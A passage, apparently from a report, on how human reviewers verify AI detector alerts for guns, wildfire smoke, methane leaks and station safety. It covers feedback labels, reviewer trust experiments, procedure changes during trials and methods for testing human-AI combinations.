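Shortcuts on the screen can have a similar effect. The methane analysts mark the real leaks in an image and then delete all the other detections with one click. This saves a lot of work, since they found more than 28,000 false alarms in 11 months, but any real leak they overlook is recorded as false. People do seem to overlook some real leaks. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) reports that only 67 per cent of the plumes found by another model were in NASA's hand-labelled catalogue.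 Some of the plumes missing from the catalogue may be false alarms, but a team that treated them all as false could train its detector to miss real leaks.

A reviewer may also click "reject" when an event is real but unimportant. For example, a lookout might reject a smoke alert because he knows that a farmer is burning stubble. That is the right decision for the fire crew, but using it as a training label would teach the detector that real smoke isn't smoke. The reviewer could instead record separately whether the target is there and whether anyone needs to respond. Short reason codes such as "real smoke, planned burn" or "real gun, police officer" would keep the two answers separate. The reviewer can add the code after dealing with the alert, so it needn't delay the response.

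If a reviewer confirms whatever the detector flags, the training set mostly repeats the detector's own answers, and the problem is hard to spot. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes an experiment in which an image classifier labelled 50 or 80 per cent of its new training pictures itself. Over 90 rounds, the training set grew from 50,000 pictures to 500,000, and accuracy improved by 2.4 per cent in the first case and 1.6 per cent in the second. But the classifier's bias towards the answer "dog" also grew, faster when it labelled more of the pictures, and a team that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this.

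Second labels catch many careless mistakes. Lostanlen and colleagues collected pictures from the web and had five volunteers label each one, in batches of 150 that each took less than 15 minutes. In the methane programme, at least two analysts verify each leak, and a third confirms any leak that the programme reports to companies or governments.

In the gun example, a second reviewer could check only the 131 confirmed clips, which would take about 65 minutes a day. If she is equally good and makes mistakes independently, she will confirm about 73 real guns and 2 or 3 false alarms, so the share of wrong labels falls from 38 to about 3 per cent. Requiring two confirmations was a bad rule for sending the police because it missed too many guns, but it works better for a training set, where leaving out the disputed clips loses only a few examples.

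More reviewers won't help if the image doesn't contain enough information to decide. The gibbon researchers sometimes had to listen to a recording because they couldn't tell from an image of the sound whether it was a gibbon. For a gun alert, the best evidence is usually what the police find. The officer at Lawton Chiles Middle School labeled the clarinet more reliably than any number of people looking at the image could have. But police check only the alerts that reach them, so the 9 guns the reviewer rejects each day will stay in the training set labeled as harmless objects unless somebody else reports them.

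## What giving feedback does to operators' trust

Correcting a detector's mistakes can improve the detector, but it may also change how much the reviewer trusts it. In experiments where people checked a detector's output, those who did more correcting trusted it less or about the same. Many people would expect trust to rise instead, because correcting gives the reviewer some control over a system whose errors would otherwise just annoy her. Experiments on control give this some support, but most measured whether people would use a system, not whether they trusted it.

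### Why people expect trust to rise

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict high school students' maths test results, with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers offered them a statistical model's predictions but warned that these were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the predictions unchanged or not at all, 32 per cent chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it.

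In a second study, with 816 people, the share rose from 47 to about 70 per cent. It made almost no difference whether people could adjust the predictions by 10 percentiles or only 2, so they seem to have wanted some control but not much. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with predictions of bicycle rentals. The option to adjust the model raised its use from 51 to 74 per cent, but showing people how the model worked had no significant effect on their choice.

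A third study by Dietvorst and colleagues comes closer to measuring trust, which isn't the same as choosing to use a model. People made ten predictions by a method the researchers assigned, learned how far off the results were, and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30 per cent chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12 per cent of those who had been forced to accept its predictions. The people who had been able to adjust the model also had more confidence in it relative to themselves. This may be partly because the other group made no predictions of their own, so they never found out how bad they were at the task.

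In all these studies people changed the model's output, but the model learned nothing from them. A reviewer's rejection changes the output by stopping the alert, but it can also become a training label. Giving that kind of feedback is more like speaking up in a meeting, where people care whether anyone listens. Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza (1995), in *Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams*, studied how team members react when a decision takes their input into account. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, summarise this study as showing that people trust a leader more if the leader considers their input and less if the leader ignores it.

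A reviewer who has rejected the same steam vent 400 times might feel ignored in the same way, or she might never have expected anyone to listen. Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2007), in *Procedural justice in authority relations*, found that having a say affects people's view of a procedure less when they depend heavily on the authority's decisions. The researchers suggest that such people assume the authority may not consider their views. Outsourced reviewers with no influence over retraining may assume the same, but the experiments were about people in authority, not software.

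### A face detector with 18 planned mistakes

Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to react to software much as they react to a team leader. They predicted that trust would rise if the system improved after people corrected it and fall if it didn't. They tested this with 153 paid online workers, who checked what they believed was an AI system for finding faces in pictures. The researchers had drawn the boxes marking faces by hand, so that everyone saw 18 mistakes in 90 pictures. The mistakes were boxes around things that weren't faces and faces with no box.

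Every participant judged whether the system had got each picture right. About half also fixed its mistakes by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds of 30 pictures while it supposedly updated. They told the others only that their answers would go to the researchers afterwards. Within each group, the system's accuracy rose from 70 to 80 to 90 per cent for some people, fell by the same steps for others, and stayed at 80 per cent for the rest.

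The people who fixed the boxes trusted the system less. The researchers measured trust at the end by asking people how much they agreed with three statements, such as "The system performs reliably." The reported statistics imply that the two groups' ratings differed by about 0.45 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, there would be about a 62 per cent chance that a random person who had fixed boxes would give a lower rating than a random person who hadn't. Those who fixed boxes also gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy after each round.

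The researchers found no significant effect of the accuracy trend on trust, and the gap in trust between the two groups did not depend on the trend. People did notice whether accuracy was rising or falling, and those who fixed boxes were more likely to believe the system was using their corrections when accuracy rose than when it stayed the same. There were only about 25 people for each combination of task and trend, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from improvement.

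The comparison group in this experiment only pointed out mistakes, which is roughly what an alert reviewer does when she presses "confirm" or "reject". The result suggests that fixing mistakes by hand lowers trust compared with only pointing them out. This is uncertain, because the people who fixed boxes also believed the system was learning from them, and either difference could have caused the gap. The result doesn't show that giving verdicts lowers trust, because everyone gave verdicts.

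### Repeating the test with fixed accuracy

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, separated these two possibilities. Their first experiment used the same face detector with 107 people, three rounds of 30 pictures and a constant accuracy of 80 per cent. Some people only said whether each picture was right, while others also fixed the boxes. In both groups, the researchers told some people that the system was learning and others that it wasn't. Two of the four combinations reuse data from 2020, so the experiment is not an independent repeat.

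Telling people that the system was learning did not significantly affect any of the measures. But the message may not have been very convincing. People who received it rated their agreement that the system used their feedback correctly at an average of 4.7 out of 7, only a little above neutral.

The effects of fixing boxes were weaker than before:

| Measure | 2020 experiment, 153 people | 2026 experiment, 107 people |
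|---|---|---|
| Trust | Lower | No significant difference |
| Estimated accuracy | Lower | Not significant (reported as p = 0.050) |
| Perceived change over the session | No significant difference | More negative |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if fixing boxes had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The test statistic reported for estimated accuracy gives a p-value of about 0.057, slightly above the reported 0.050. The one for perceived change gives about 0.0495, which is barely significant. If fixing boxes affected none of the three measures, three independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 14 per cent of the time.

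The paper's introduction and abstract claim more than these results support. The introduction says that in the first experiment, people who fixed boxes considered the system significantly less accurate and trusted it less, but the results section reports no significant effect on either measure. The abstract adds that this happened whether or not the system improved. Only the 2020 experiment could have shown that, because the system's accuracy never changed in the 2026 experiment.

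The 2026 experiment doesn't show that fixing boxes is harmless either. If the true effect on trust were as large as the one measured in 2020, an experiment with 107 people would fail to find a significant difference more than a third of the time. Together, the two experiments give moderate evidence that fixing mistakes by hand makes people think worse of a detector, but only the 2020 experiment gives evidence that it lowers their trust.

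### When the answer is partly a matter of opinion

For their other two experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues used a program that decides whether a passage comes from a history or a computer science textbook. It was right 80 per cent of the time and listed the five words that had most influenced each decision. One group gave the program no feedback, another corrected the topic and rated how relevant the words were, and a third did both and also chose its own five words. Choosing the five words that best reveal a passage's topic is partly a matter of opinion, although the topic itself is not.

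Feedback made no significant difference to trust or estimated accuracy, either among 144 online workers or among 94 students. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people choosing words feel they are teaching the program to think as they do, while people fixing boxes feel they are cleaning up after it. This explanation is plausible and fits the earlier study of security analysts, who kept more of their AI assistant's text when it followed their own instructions. But the two tasks differed in other ways (for example, only the text program explained its decisions), and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity directly. The effect in the 2026 face experiment was also weak, so there may be little to explain.

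The experiments showed more clearly that people's estimates of accuracy drifted when the systems' accuracy did not. Between the first and third rounds, estimates fell in the 2026 face experiment and rose in both text experiments, even though the students in the text experiments saw the passages in varying orders. If an organisation asks reviewers whether a retrained detector has improved, they could therefore give a confident answer that has little to do with the detector's performance.

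### Why fixing a mistake might make it memorable

The proposed explanation is that people remember mistakes better when they have to fix them. Suppose it takes five seconds to judge a picture and another 15 to redraw the boxes if they are wrong. In a round of 30 pictures with six mistakes, someone who only judges the pictures spends 20 per cent of the time on mistakes, while someone who also corrects the boxes spends half. If the person making corrections later estimates the system's accuracy from memory, she will probably guess too low.

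Honeycutt and colleagues also mention the simpler possibility that people found the extra work inconvenient and marked the system down for it. Neither paper tested what people remembered. Having people redraw the correct boxes as well could help tell the two explanations apart. The extra attention to correct answers should raise their estimates of accuracy if memory is the cause, whereas the extra work should lower them if annoyance is the cause.

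A reviewer working through an alert queue may form a poor impression of the detector even if she corrects none of its errors. In the running example of gun detection, she sees every false alert but none of the harmless clips that the detector correctly ignored. Having to draw a box or type a reason for every rejection might lower her opinion further, or her opinion might already be too low for this to make a difference.

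It is hard to predict from these experiments how giving feedback will affect operators' trust. The participants were paid online workers or students, and sessions in the 2026 face experiment lasted about 11 minutes. Nobody was harmed if a participant overlooked a face. No system learned from the corrections, and participants had to respond to every item, whereas many deployed systems let people choose when to give feedback. The researchers measured what participants said about the system, but not whether they relied on it. A reviewer who works with one detector for two years will see it retrained several times, and a single missed gun would probably affect her trust more than 18 badly placed boxes.

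### What a monitoring team could try

The easiest change is to keep the verdict quick and leave detailed labeling for later or for someone else. A reviewer could reject an umbrella with one click, and a colleague could draw a box around it the next day. The face experiments tested something close to this. They showed a clear benefit for trust in 2020 but no significant benefit in 2026. The change is worth making even if it doesn't improve trust, because responders would get their answer sooner.

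A team could also show reviewers what changed because of their feedback. For the factory camera described earlier, the message might be: "You kept rejecting steam from this vent. We masked it on Tuesday, and the 20 false alerts a day have stopped." *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) suggests that people may rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake partly because they doubt it can learn. A specific example would address that doubt better than a general promise. The face experiments tested the general promise, which had no significant effect. They also tested an unexplained rise in accuracy, which made people more likely to believe that the system used their corrections but didn't detectably raise their trust. They did not test a message that links a particular correction to a particular improvement.

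Such messages should include bad news. If a retrained detector raises 200 fewer false alerts a day but misses five more guns in a test, reviewers need to know both numbers. A message that mentioned only the drop in false alerts would raise their trust when they should be more careful.

Another option is to show the detector's measured accuracy beside the list of its errors, so that reviewers don't have to judge it from memory. The gun detector in the running example raises no alert on 99.9 per cent of harmless clips, but 92 per cent of its alerts are wrong, so reviewers should probably see both figures, along with the best available estimate of how many guns the detector misses.

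Evidence is mixed on whether telling operators how well a detector performs increases their trust in it. In the sonar experiment by Knocton and colleagues, people who knew the detector's false alarm rate trusted it more. But *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites research arguing that people value an algorithm's advice less as they see more of its performance. Dietvorst and colleagues also describe earlier work in which people avoided a model after seeing its errors, even when they recognised that it was more accurate than a person. The studies of adjustable models can't settle the question, because all participants were told the model's average error. If accurate figures lower a reviewer's trust, that may be the right result, since the reviewer may have trusted the detector too much before.

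Finally, a team could give reviewers a little control, such as letting them adjust the threshold for their own cameras within a narrow range. In the prediction studies, limited control clearly made people more willing to use a model, but those models didn't raise alerts. A narrow range is sensible because people often made the model's predictions worse by adjusting them. In the second round of the third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who chose to adjust the predictions by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust them freely.

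The harm from a bad adjustment is harder to see with a gun detector, because a reviewer who raised the threshold would notice the shorter queue at once but not the extra guns the detector missed.

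## How procedures change during a trial

Organisations make many adjustments in their first months with a detector, such as moving the threshold, masking parts of the picture and changing who receives the alerts. Most of these changes are sensible, because nobody can predict every source of steam or every habit of the staff. But they make a trial hard to judge, since the arrangement tested in the first week may be very different from the final one.

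### Silent, advisory and live

A cautious trial usually has three stages. In the first, *silent running*, the detector scores live material but nobody on duty receives its alerts, so a mistake wastes only the developers' time. The developers check the alerts afterwards, choose a threshold and mask places that cause many false alarms.

In *advisory use*, staff receive the alerts but can ignore them, and the old procedures stay in force. The organisation learns how many alerts staff can handle and which ones they want. It may transfer the review of alerts from the developer's engineers to its own staff, shorten the list of recipients or switch alerts off at night. It may also change what counts as a true alert. For example, a developer will count the correct detection of a newspaper on a platform as a success, but a station supervisor may not want alerts about newspapers.

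In *live use*, someone has to act on each confirmed alert. The threshold should be fairly stable by then, and procedures tend to change after incidents or when new sites are added. For example, Baltimore County changed whom administrators should contact about an alert after police handcuffed a student at Kenwood High School.

Trials don't always follow this order. In one California trial, fire crews were driving to detected fires within weeks of the start, while the developer's engineers were still checking every detection by hand.

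### From a test set to eleven clinics

A trial on site can reveal problems that a test on stored images misses. An early example is the trial of Google's software for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60 per cent of people with diabetes every year, but Fudzilla reports that the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. If those specialists had done all the screening, each would have had about 13,500 patients a year.

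*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* describes a test of such software on 25,326 images from the Thai screening programme. All the images were "gradable", meaning clear enough to assess. Clinics also produce blurred and dark photos, so the test couldn't show how many patients would leave without a result.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. The nurses assessed each photo before sending it to an ophthalmologist, and some were better at assessing photos than others. The researchers found that local conditions affected both the software's performance and the nurses' work. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* calls this one of the first published studies of its kind.

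*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) then reported how the software performed within Thailand's health system. The software detected 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 per cent for retina specialists, and both had a false positive rate of about 4.5 per cent. The study was prospective, meaning the researchers planned the measurements before the patients arrived.

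### Smoke cameras in California

Procedures changed in a less orderly way during California's wildfire trial. The University of California San Diego runs ALERTCalifornia, a network of more than a thousand cameras on peaks and towers. According to NVIDIA's *How AI Helps Fight Wildfires in California*, the company DigitalPath first built a system to confirm fires by camera after someone had called 911. People could not look through all the images, so the company turned to a detector.

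The developers trained the system on archived footage in which they had marked features such as columns of smoke and smoke bent by the wind, according to Government Technology. Local conditions could still cause false alarms, as in an earlier trial in Sonoma County, where steam from the Geysers, a geothermal field, set off a detector. An outside adviser quoted in Scientific American's *AI Could Spot Wildfires Faster Than Humans* estimated that the Sonoma system would need to see at least 70 real fires before it had enough information.

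In the summer of 2023, CAL FIRE, California's firefighting agency, began a trial of machine learning smoke detection in six of its units, from Shasta-Trinity in the north to San Bernardino in the south. When the detector finds possible smoke, it draws a red rectangle on the screen and shows its certainty as a percentage. A CAL FIRE operator then decides whether the alert is serious, according to Seed Daily.

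During the trial, DigitalPath's engineers also monitored the system day and night and checked by hand every incident it identified as a fire, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *California Firefighters Are Training AI To Detect Wildfires* (2023). It is unclear whether they did this before or after firefighters saw the alert, but one text message suggests it was before. The Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?* describes a battalion chief waking just before 3 a.m. to a text saying that an anomaly "has been confirmed in your area of interest". Crews put out the fire, on Mount Laguna in San Diego County, when it was ten feet across. ThePrint, apparently describing the same fire, reports that about 60 firefighters responded and put it out within 45 minutes.

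The trial's best-known success, in August, came from San Diego, which was not among the six units CAL FIRE named when it announced the trial. Unless the list had changed by then, San Diego was outside the trial area.

Many alerts were false. *California deploys AI-powered wildfire detection systems* lists fog, haze, tractor dust and geothermal steam as causes, and Seed Daily adds insects in front of the lens and cloud shadows. CAL FIRE's specialists rejected these alerts, and the developers used their decisions to improve the detector. Rogers, in *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires*, writes that the software "had to be taught" not to report steam from the Geysers, but doesn't say whether the developers retrained it or masked the area. Masking could also hide a real fire. False alerts from the other causes became less of a problem, but two years after the trial began, the software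 still sometimes confused smoke with clouds and dust storms.

In the first two months, the system alerted CAL FIRE to 128 incidents before anyone called 911, and 77 of them (60 per cent) turned out to be fires, according to the Los Angeles Times. This differs from the detector's own precision, which was lower if the engineers had already removed obvious fog and dust. The count also excludes fires that someone reported before the alert, but includes nearly all the false alerts, because people rarely call 911 about a fire that doesn't exist. So more than 60 per cent of all the alerts that reached firefighters may have been real.

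All 21 of CAL FIRE's command centres had the detector by September 2023, before a second season, according to the California Wildfire & Forest Resilience Task Force's *CAL FIRE's and ALERTCalifornia's Fire Detection AI Program*. Alerts now go to duty officers and command centre staff. In the Santa Barbara Independent's *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early*, Phillip SeLegue, CAL FIRE's head of fire intelligence, says that trained personnel review every alert, though he doesn't say who employs them.

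### What the fire counts leave out

CAL FIRE and its partners have published these figures:

| Period | Fires the system found | Found before any 911 call | All wildfires in CAL FIRE's area |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two months of trial, 2023 | not given | 77 | not given |
| 2024 | 1,668 | 636 (38%) | 7,553 |
| 2025 | about 3,600 | over 50% | not given |

The 2025 figures come from SeLegue, in an announcement by the camera maker Axis that SecurityInfoWatch reported. The reported number of fires more than doubled in a year. New cameras can't explain much of the increase, because the network grew only from 1,032 cameras at the start of the trial to about 1,240 in May 2026 (Pineda and Peterson, 2026, *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI*). The model may have improved, someone may have lowered the threshold, or there may have been more fires.

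The counting method may also have changed. SeLegue says the system "alerted us to 3,600 fires", but the same announcement describes about 3,600 incidents in which ALERTCalifornia supported the response. Those incidents could include fires that a passer-by reported and firefighters then watched on camera.

None of the annual figures includes false alerts, so nobody can calculate the detector's precision, how many alerts reviewers rejected, or how often crews drove out to false alarms. Patrick Roberts of the research group RAND told Pineda and Peterson that false alarms can take up a lot of time and attention.

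Only the 2024 figures give any information about misses. The cameras picked up 22 per cent of that year's wildfires and found 8 per cent before any call. The 22 per cent is the sensitivity of the whole system, so it counts fires in places no camera can see, such as canyon bottoms. Some of the other 5,885 fires may have been in view but scored too low, and reviewers may have rejected a few.

Finding a fire first doesn't prove that it would otherwise have grown. Officials often say that the system's successes are the fires nobody hears about, and they may be right. CAL FIRE could have tested this by comparing similar fires in areas with and without the detector, but it extended the system to every centre, which left no areas without it to compare.

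### A year at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) kept a much fuller record of what it changed. From October 2022 to September 2023, it tested software on the existing cameras at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London. The software was meant to detect a range of things, including people on the track, passengers lingering near the platform edge, wheelchair users (the station had no lift), weapons, litter and fare evasion. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* covers the trial (PoC means proof of concept).

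Station supervisors saw the alerts on a desktop computer or an iPad and chose one of three verdicts: valid with action required, valid with no action required, or invalid. The second option was for correct but unimportant detections, such as a colleague behind a barrier. TfL had agreed with the trade unions that using the system would be voluntary.

Supervisors' complaints and TfL's own checks led to a series of changes:

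| Change | TfL's reason | Effect on the figures |
|---|---|---|
| No more litter alerts | Correct alerts about newspapers and cups annoyed staff | Fewer correct alerts |
| No more bike and e-scooter alerts | The software couldn't tell e-scooters from children's scooters | Fewer false alerts |
| One platform gate left out | Drivers passed it whenever they emptied a train | Fewer correct alerts |
| No alerts when the station was closed, except for people on the track | Night supervisors already knew who was there | Other events at night raised no alert |
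| Parents with children no longer counted as "tailgating" through fare gates | Alerts rose sharply at school travel times | Correct detections became invalid ones |
| Alerts closed automatically after an hour | Some supervisors answered hours or days later | Shorter average response time |

The last change would have shortened the average response time even if no supervisor had answered any faster.

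The system produced more than 44,000 alerts. It acknowledged 25,000 automatically, mostly for fare evasion, and sent over 19,000 to supervisors, about 55 a day. Staff acknowledged more than 60 per cent of those, but the number fell in later months. They responded to only 36 per cent of the alerts about passengers' safety, including those for behaviour that TfL associates with suicide attempts. Some supervisors used the system on every shift, while others rarely worked at the station and forgot their passwords, and a few had no interest in using it.

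TfL also reports that supervisors marked only 1 per cent of alerts as invalid. That is between 110 and 190 alerts, depending on whether TfL counted all the alerts sent to them or only those they acknowledged. But there were 644 alerts for bikes and e-scooters, which TfL switched off because so many were false. Staff acknowledged 63 per cent of crime and anti-social behaviour alerts, nearly all of which were for bikes and e-scooters. If half the bike and e-scooter alerts they acknowledged were false, they should have marked about 200 of these alone as invalid. Some supervisors probably pressed "valid, no action required" for anything that didn't matter to them, so the 1 per cent is weak evidence of accuracy.

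The counts also include simulations. The software raised six weapon alerts, but TfL reports no weapon incidents at the station. A police officer had walked around with a machete and a handgun to test the detector, and this test probably explains most or all of the six alerts.

The procedure for detecting fare evasion changed the most. TfL's team watched hours of recordings for incidents that the detector had missed, then used them to retrain it, which led to a very large increase in alerts. A rise in alerts, such as the one from 3,341 in May 2023 to 3,802 in June, therefore can't be taken as a rise in fare evasion unless the model stayed the same.

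The purpose of the system changed too. TfL had promised at the start to blur all faces. When it extended the trial by six months, it updated its privacy assessment and then stopped blurring the faces of people the software had flagged for fare evasion, so that inspectors could identify and prosecute repeat offenders. The new procedure depended on station staff to report the offenders they saw, but they made only a handful of reports, too few to build a case against anyone. According to ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms*, TfL has since looked for more locations to trial software that detects people on the tracks.

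### When people adapt to the detector

People also change their own behaviour around a detector, sometimes because staff tell them to. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, the North Carolina district that asked students to hand over their umbrellas, students hold their Chromebooks above their heads as they pass the scanners. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) explains that this helps staff see what set off an alert. It should speed up the check, but it could also mislead a reviewer, who may blame the Chromebook for an alert caused by a gun in the student's bag.

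At Willesden Green, TfL didn't have enough training data to detect aggression, so it had the software look for raised arms instead. An employee who felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio could then raise both arms to alert the supervisor.

Two high schools in Pinellas County, Florida, began testing weapon detectors in April 2026. Staff asked students to take out laptops, ring binders, glasses and umbrellas, and some students said they had to remove pens too. At one school, Palm Harbor University High, students queued in the rain. The district's head of school safety, Sean Jowell, said in WUSF's *Pinellas County school faces delays due to weapon detector test* (2026) that staff reviewed the process every day to make it more efficient. He said the other school, Gibbs High, which was testing a different system, had no delays.

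A mother with two children at Gibbs complained to the school board about long lines and said that students were leaving their school laptops at home to get through faster. Students also said that staff sometimes turned the detectors off to keep the lines moving, according to FOX 13's *Pinellas County high schools halt weapon detector pilot program*. Both practices reduce false alerts without improving the detector. Students without laptops also have a harder time in class, and guns can go undetected while the detectors are off.

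The district ended the test after ten days instead of at the end of May. The superintendent said he wanted to avoid disrupting exams, but Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas school leaders to give update on weapons detection system* attributes the decision to complaints about queues and false alarms. The district concluded it needed more trained staff and a different sensitivity setting, and it is now considering two units for occasional use. The vendors had warned of queues in the first week or two, so the whole test fell within the period they had described as untypical. The district therefore learned a lot about introducing a detector but very little about how one works once everyone is used to it.

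Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania agreed to help train Wi-AI, a system that looks for concealed guns by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. CurvePoint, the Pittsburgh company that makes Wi-AI, installed it at five of the school's doorways in December 2025. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) reports that the company's chief executive, Skip Smith, claimed 95 per cent accuracy and a 4 per cent false positive rate in laboratory tests, but said that a real school might bring surprises. The company hoped for 15 pilot districts and found six, according to CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system*.

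The detector kept flagging binders, metal water bottles and battery packs as weapons. The school put off a launch planned for September 2026, and by November it had switched the system off. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), the superintendent said of its accuracy, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." Smith replied that the school had been a test site, not an operational deployment. If so, the test was useful, because the school learned that the detector wasn't ready before anyone depended on it.

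### Why the final figure may describe no version

Suppose a school district tests the gun detector from the running example for 100 days. It starts with the lower threshold, which gives a precision of about 8 per cent, and later switches to the stricter one, which gives about 29 per cent. Precision for the whole trial is 22 per cent if the district switches after 10 days, 12 per cent if it switches after 50, and 9 per cent if it switches after 90.

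These totals combine results from both thresholds, so they don't describe either one. A district that plans to keep the stricter threshold should expect 29 per cent of its alerts to be real and to miss 20 guns a day. A trial that switched halfway would average 15 misses a day.

The district may also change its reviewers, masks and opening hours, and students may start to leave their laptops at home. If precision then rises, nobody can tell which change was responsible. A smoke detector's precision could rise just because one month has less fog than another.

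### Keeping the versions apart

The easiest remedy is to give each version of the procedure a number and a date. For every alert, the software should store the model, threshold and mask used, the team that reviewed it and the instructions they followed. The organisation can then calculate separate figures for each version.

A trial should also log outages, because a yearly total doesn't distinguish days when the system was down from days when nothing happened. At Willesden Green, a power cut, a broken processor and a SIM card that had run out of data each stopped the system.

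If the organisation keeps its recordings, it can also run the old and new models on the same footage. This removes differences in the weather or in how people behave, but can't show how reviewers would have handled the new alerts. TfL stored images of incidents for only 14 days, which fits its privacy rules but leaves little time for such a comparison.

A *frozen period* is a stretch of the trial in which nobody changes anything. Staff can still suggest improvements, and the organisation makes them all at once when the period ends. If someone finds a dangerous fault, the team should fix it immediately and start a new period.

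How long a frozen period must last depends on how quickly alerts arrive. If 60 per cent of 128 alerts are real, the margin of error on that percentage is about 8 or 9 points either way. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 1,000 alerts. At the rate of the California trial, the six centres would have needed about 16 months to collect that many, but all 21 together could have done so in less than five. Guns appear in schools so rarely that no practical frozen period would include enough cases to measure sensitivity.

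In a *staggered roll-out*, sites get the detector at different times, preferably in random order. CAL FIRE could have added its remaining 15 centres in three groups of five, a month apart. Suppose that in the month after the first group got the detector, its crews reached fires six minutes sooner, but crews at centres still without it also improved by four minutes because the roads were clearer. The detector would then have saved about two minutes, rather than the six found by comparing the first group's times before and after.

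Staggering the rollout leaves the last centres without a possibly useful tool for two months, but an agency often needs that time anyway to train its staff.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A trial also needs a rule, written before it starts, for when to extend it and when to stop. Otherwise an organisation can stop whenever the figures look good. Suppose a detector's true precision is 50 per cent, it raises 20 alerts a week, and the organisation wants at least 60 per cent. In any single week, the detector has a 25 per cent chance of reaching the target by luck. Over eight weeks, the chance that it does so at least once is 90 per cent. If the organisation instead judges all 160 alerts together, the chance of passing by luck is less than 1 per cent.

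The rule should cover harm as well as success. A school could decide, for example, to pause a trial if students wait more than 15 minutes on three mornings in a row. The school could then give parents a reason for the pause that didn't depend on who had complained most.

Hempfield had a rule of this kind. According to Reese, the districts would sign a full contract only if Wi-AI met certain performance targets. TechSpot reports that Hempfield will also get its money back because the system never went into full-time use. CurvePoint had expected to finish testing in April 2026, but the school didn't switch the detector off until the autumn.

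The target of 95 per cent accuracy was also a poor one, because where guns are rare, a detector that never raised an alert would meet it. The superintendent of Chartiers Valley, the first district to test Wi-AI, says that a high school may have 1,000 students coming in within 20 to 25 minutes. Even at the 4 per cent false positive rate that CurvePoint claimed for its laboratory tests, 40 of them would set off a false alert, about one every half minute. The school could have better judged whether its staff could use the detector if the trial had set a limit on false alerts each morning and a minimum share of hidden test guns that the detector must find.

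## How to test whether human verification works

A human check works if the detector and the reviewer together do better than the organisation could without the reviewer. To find out, the organisation needs to test the detector alone, people alone, and both together on the same events.

A fair test compares the detector and reviewer together against the detector alone at its better threshold. In the running example, 100 of a day's 1,000,000 clips show guns. With the lower threshold and the fallible reviewer, who confirms 90 per cent of true alerts and 5 per cent of false ones, police are alerted to about 81 of the guns and get 50 false alarms. An organisation without reviewers would choose the stricter threshold, which would alert police to about 80 guns and give them 200 false alarms. The reviewer therefore helps police learn of one more gun and prevents 150 false alarms, with about nine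 hours of work.

People alone would need more than 8,000 hours to watch a day's clips at 30 seconds each, so the organisation has to test them on a sample. A random sample of 10,000 clips contains one gun on average, so it has to add clips known to show guns. The organisation can test all three arrangements on the same stored clips, but reviewers will know that no police response depends on their answers, so it also needs a test during live work.

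The test should time each alert from the event until the responder hears about it, and report the slowest alerts as well as the average. An average of 40 seconds could mean that 95 alerts took about 10 seconds each and five took ten minutes each.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Researchers have often made this three-way comparison in experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences using Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

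People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of −0.23 means a random score from people with AI would beat a random score from the better of the two alone about 44 per cent of the time.

The results varied enormously, and much depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single study, which used the same screen design and an equally accurate AI, show the difference:

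| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine.

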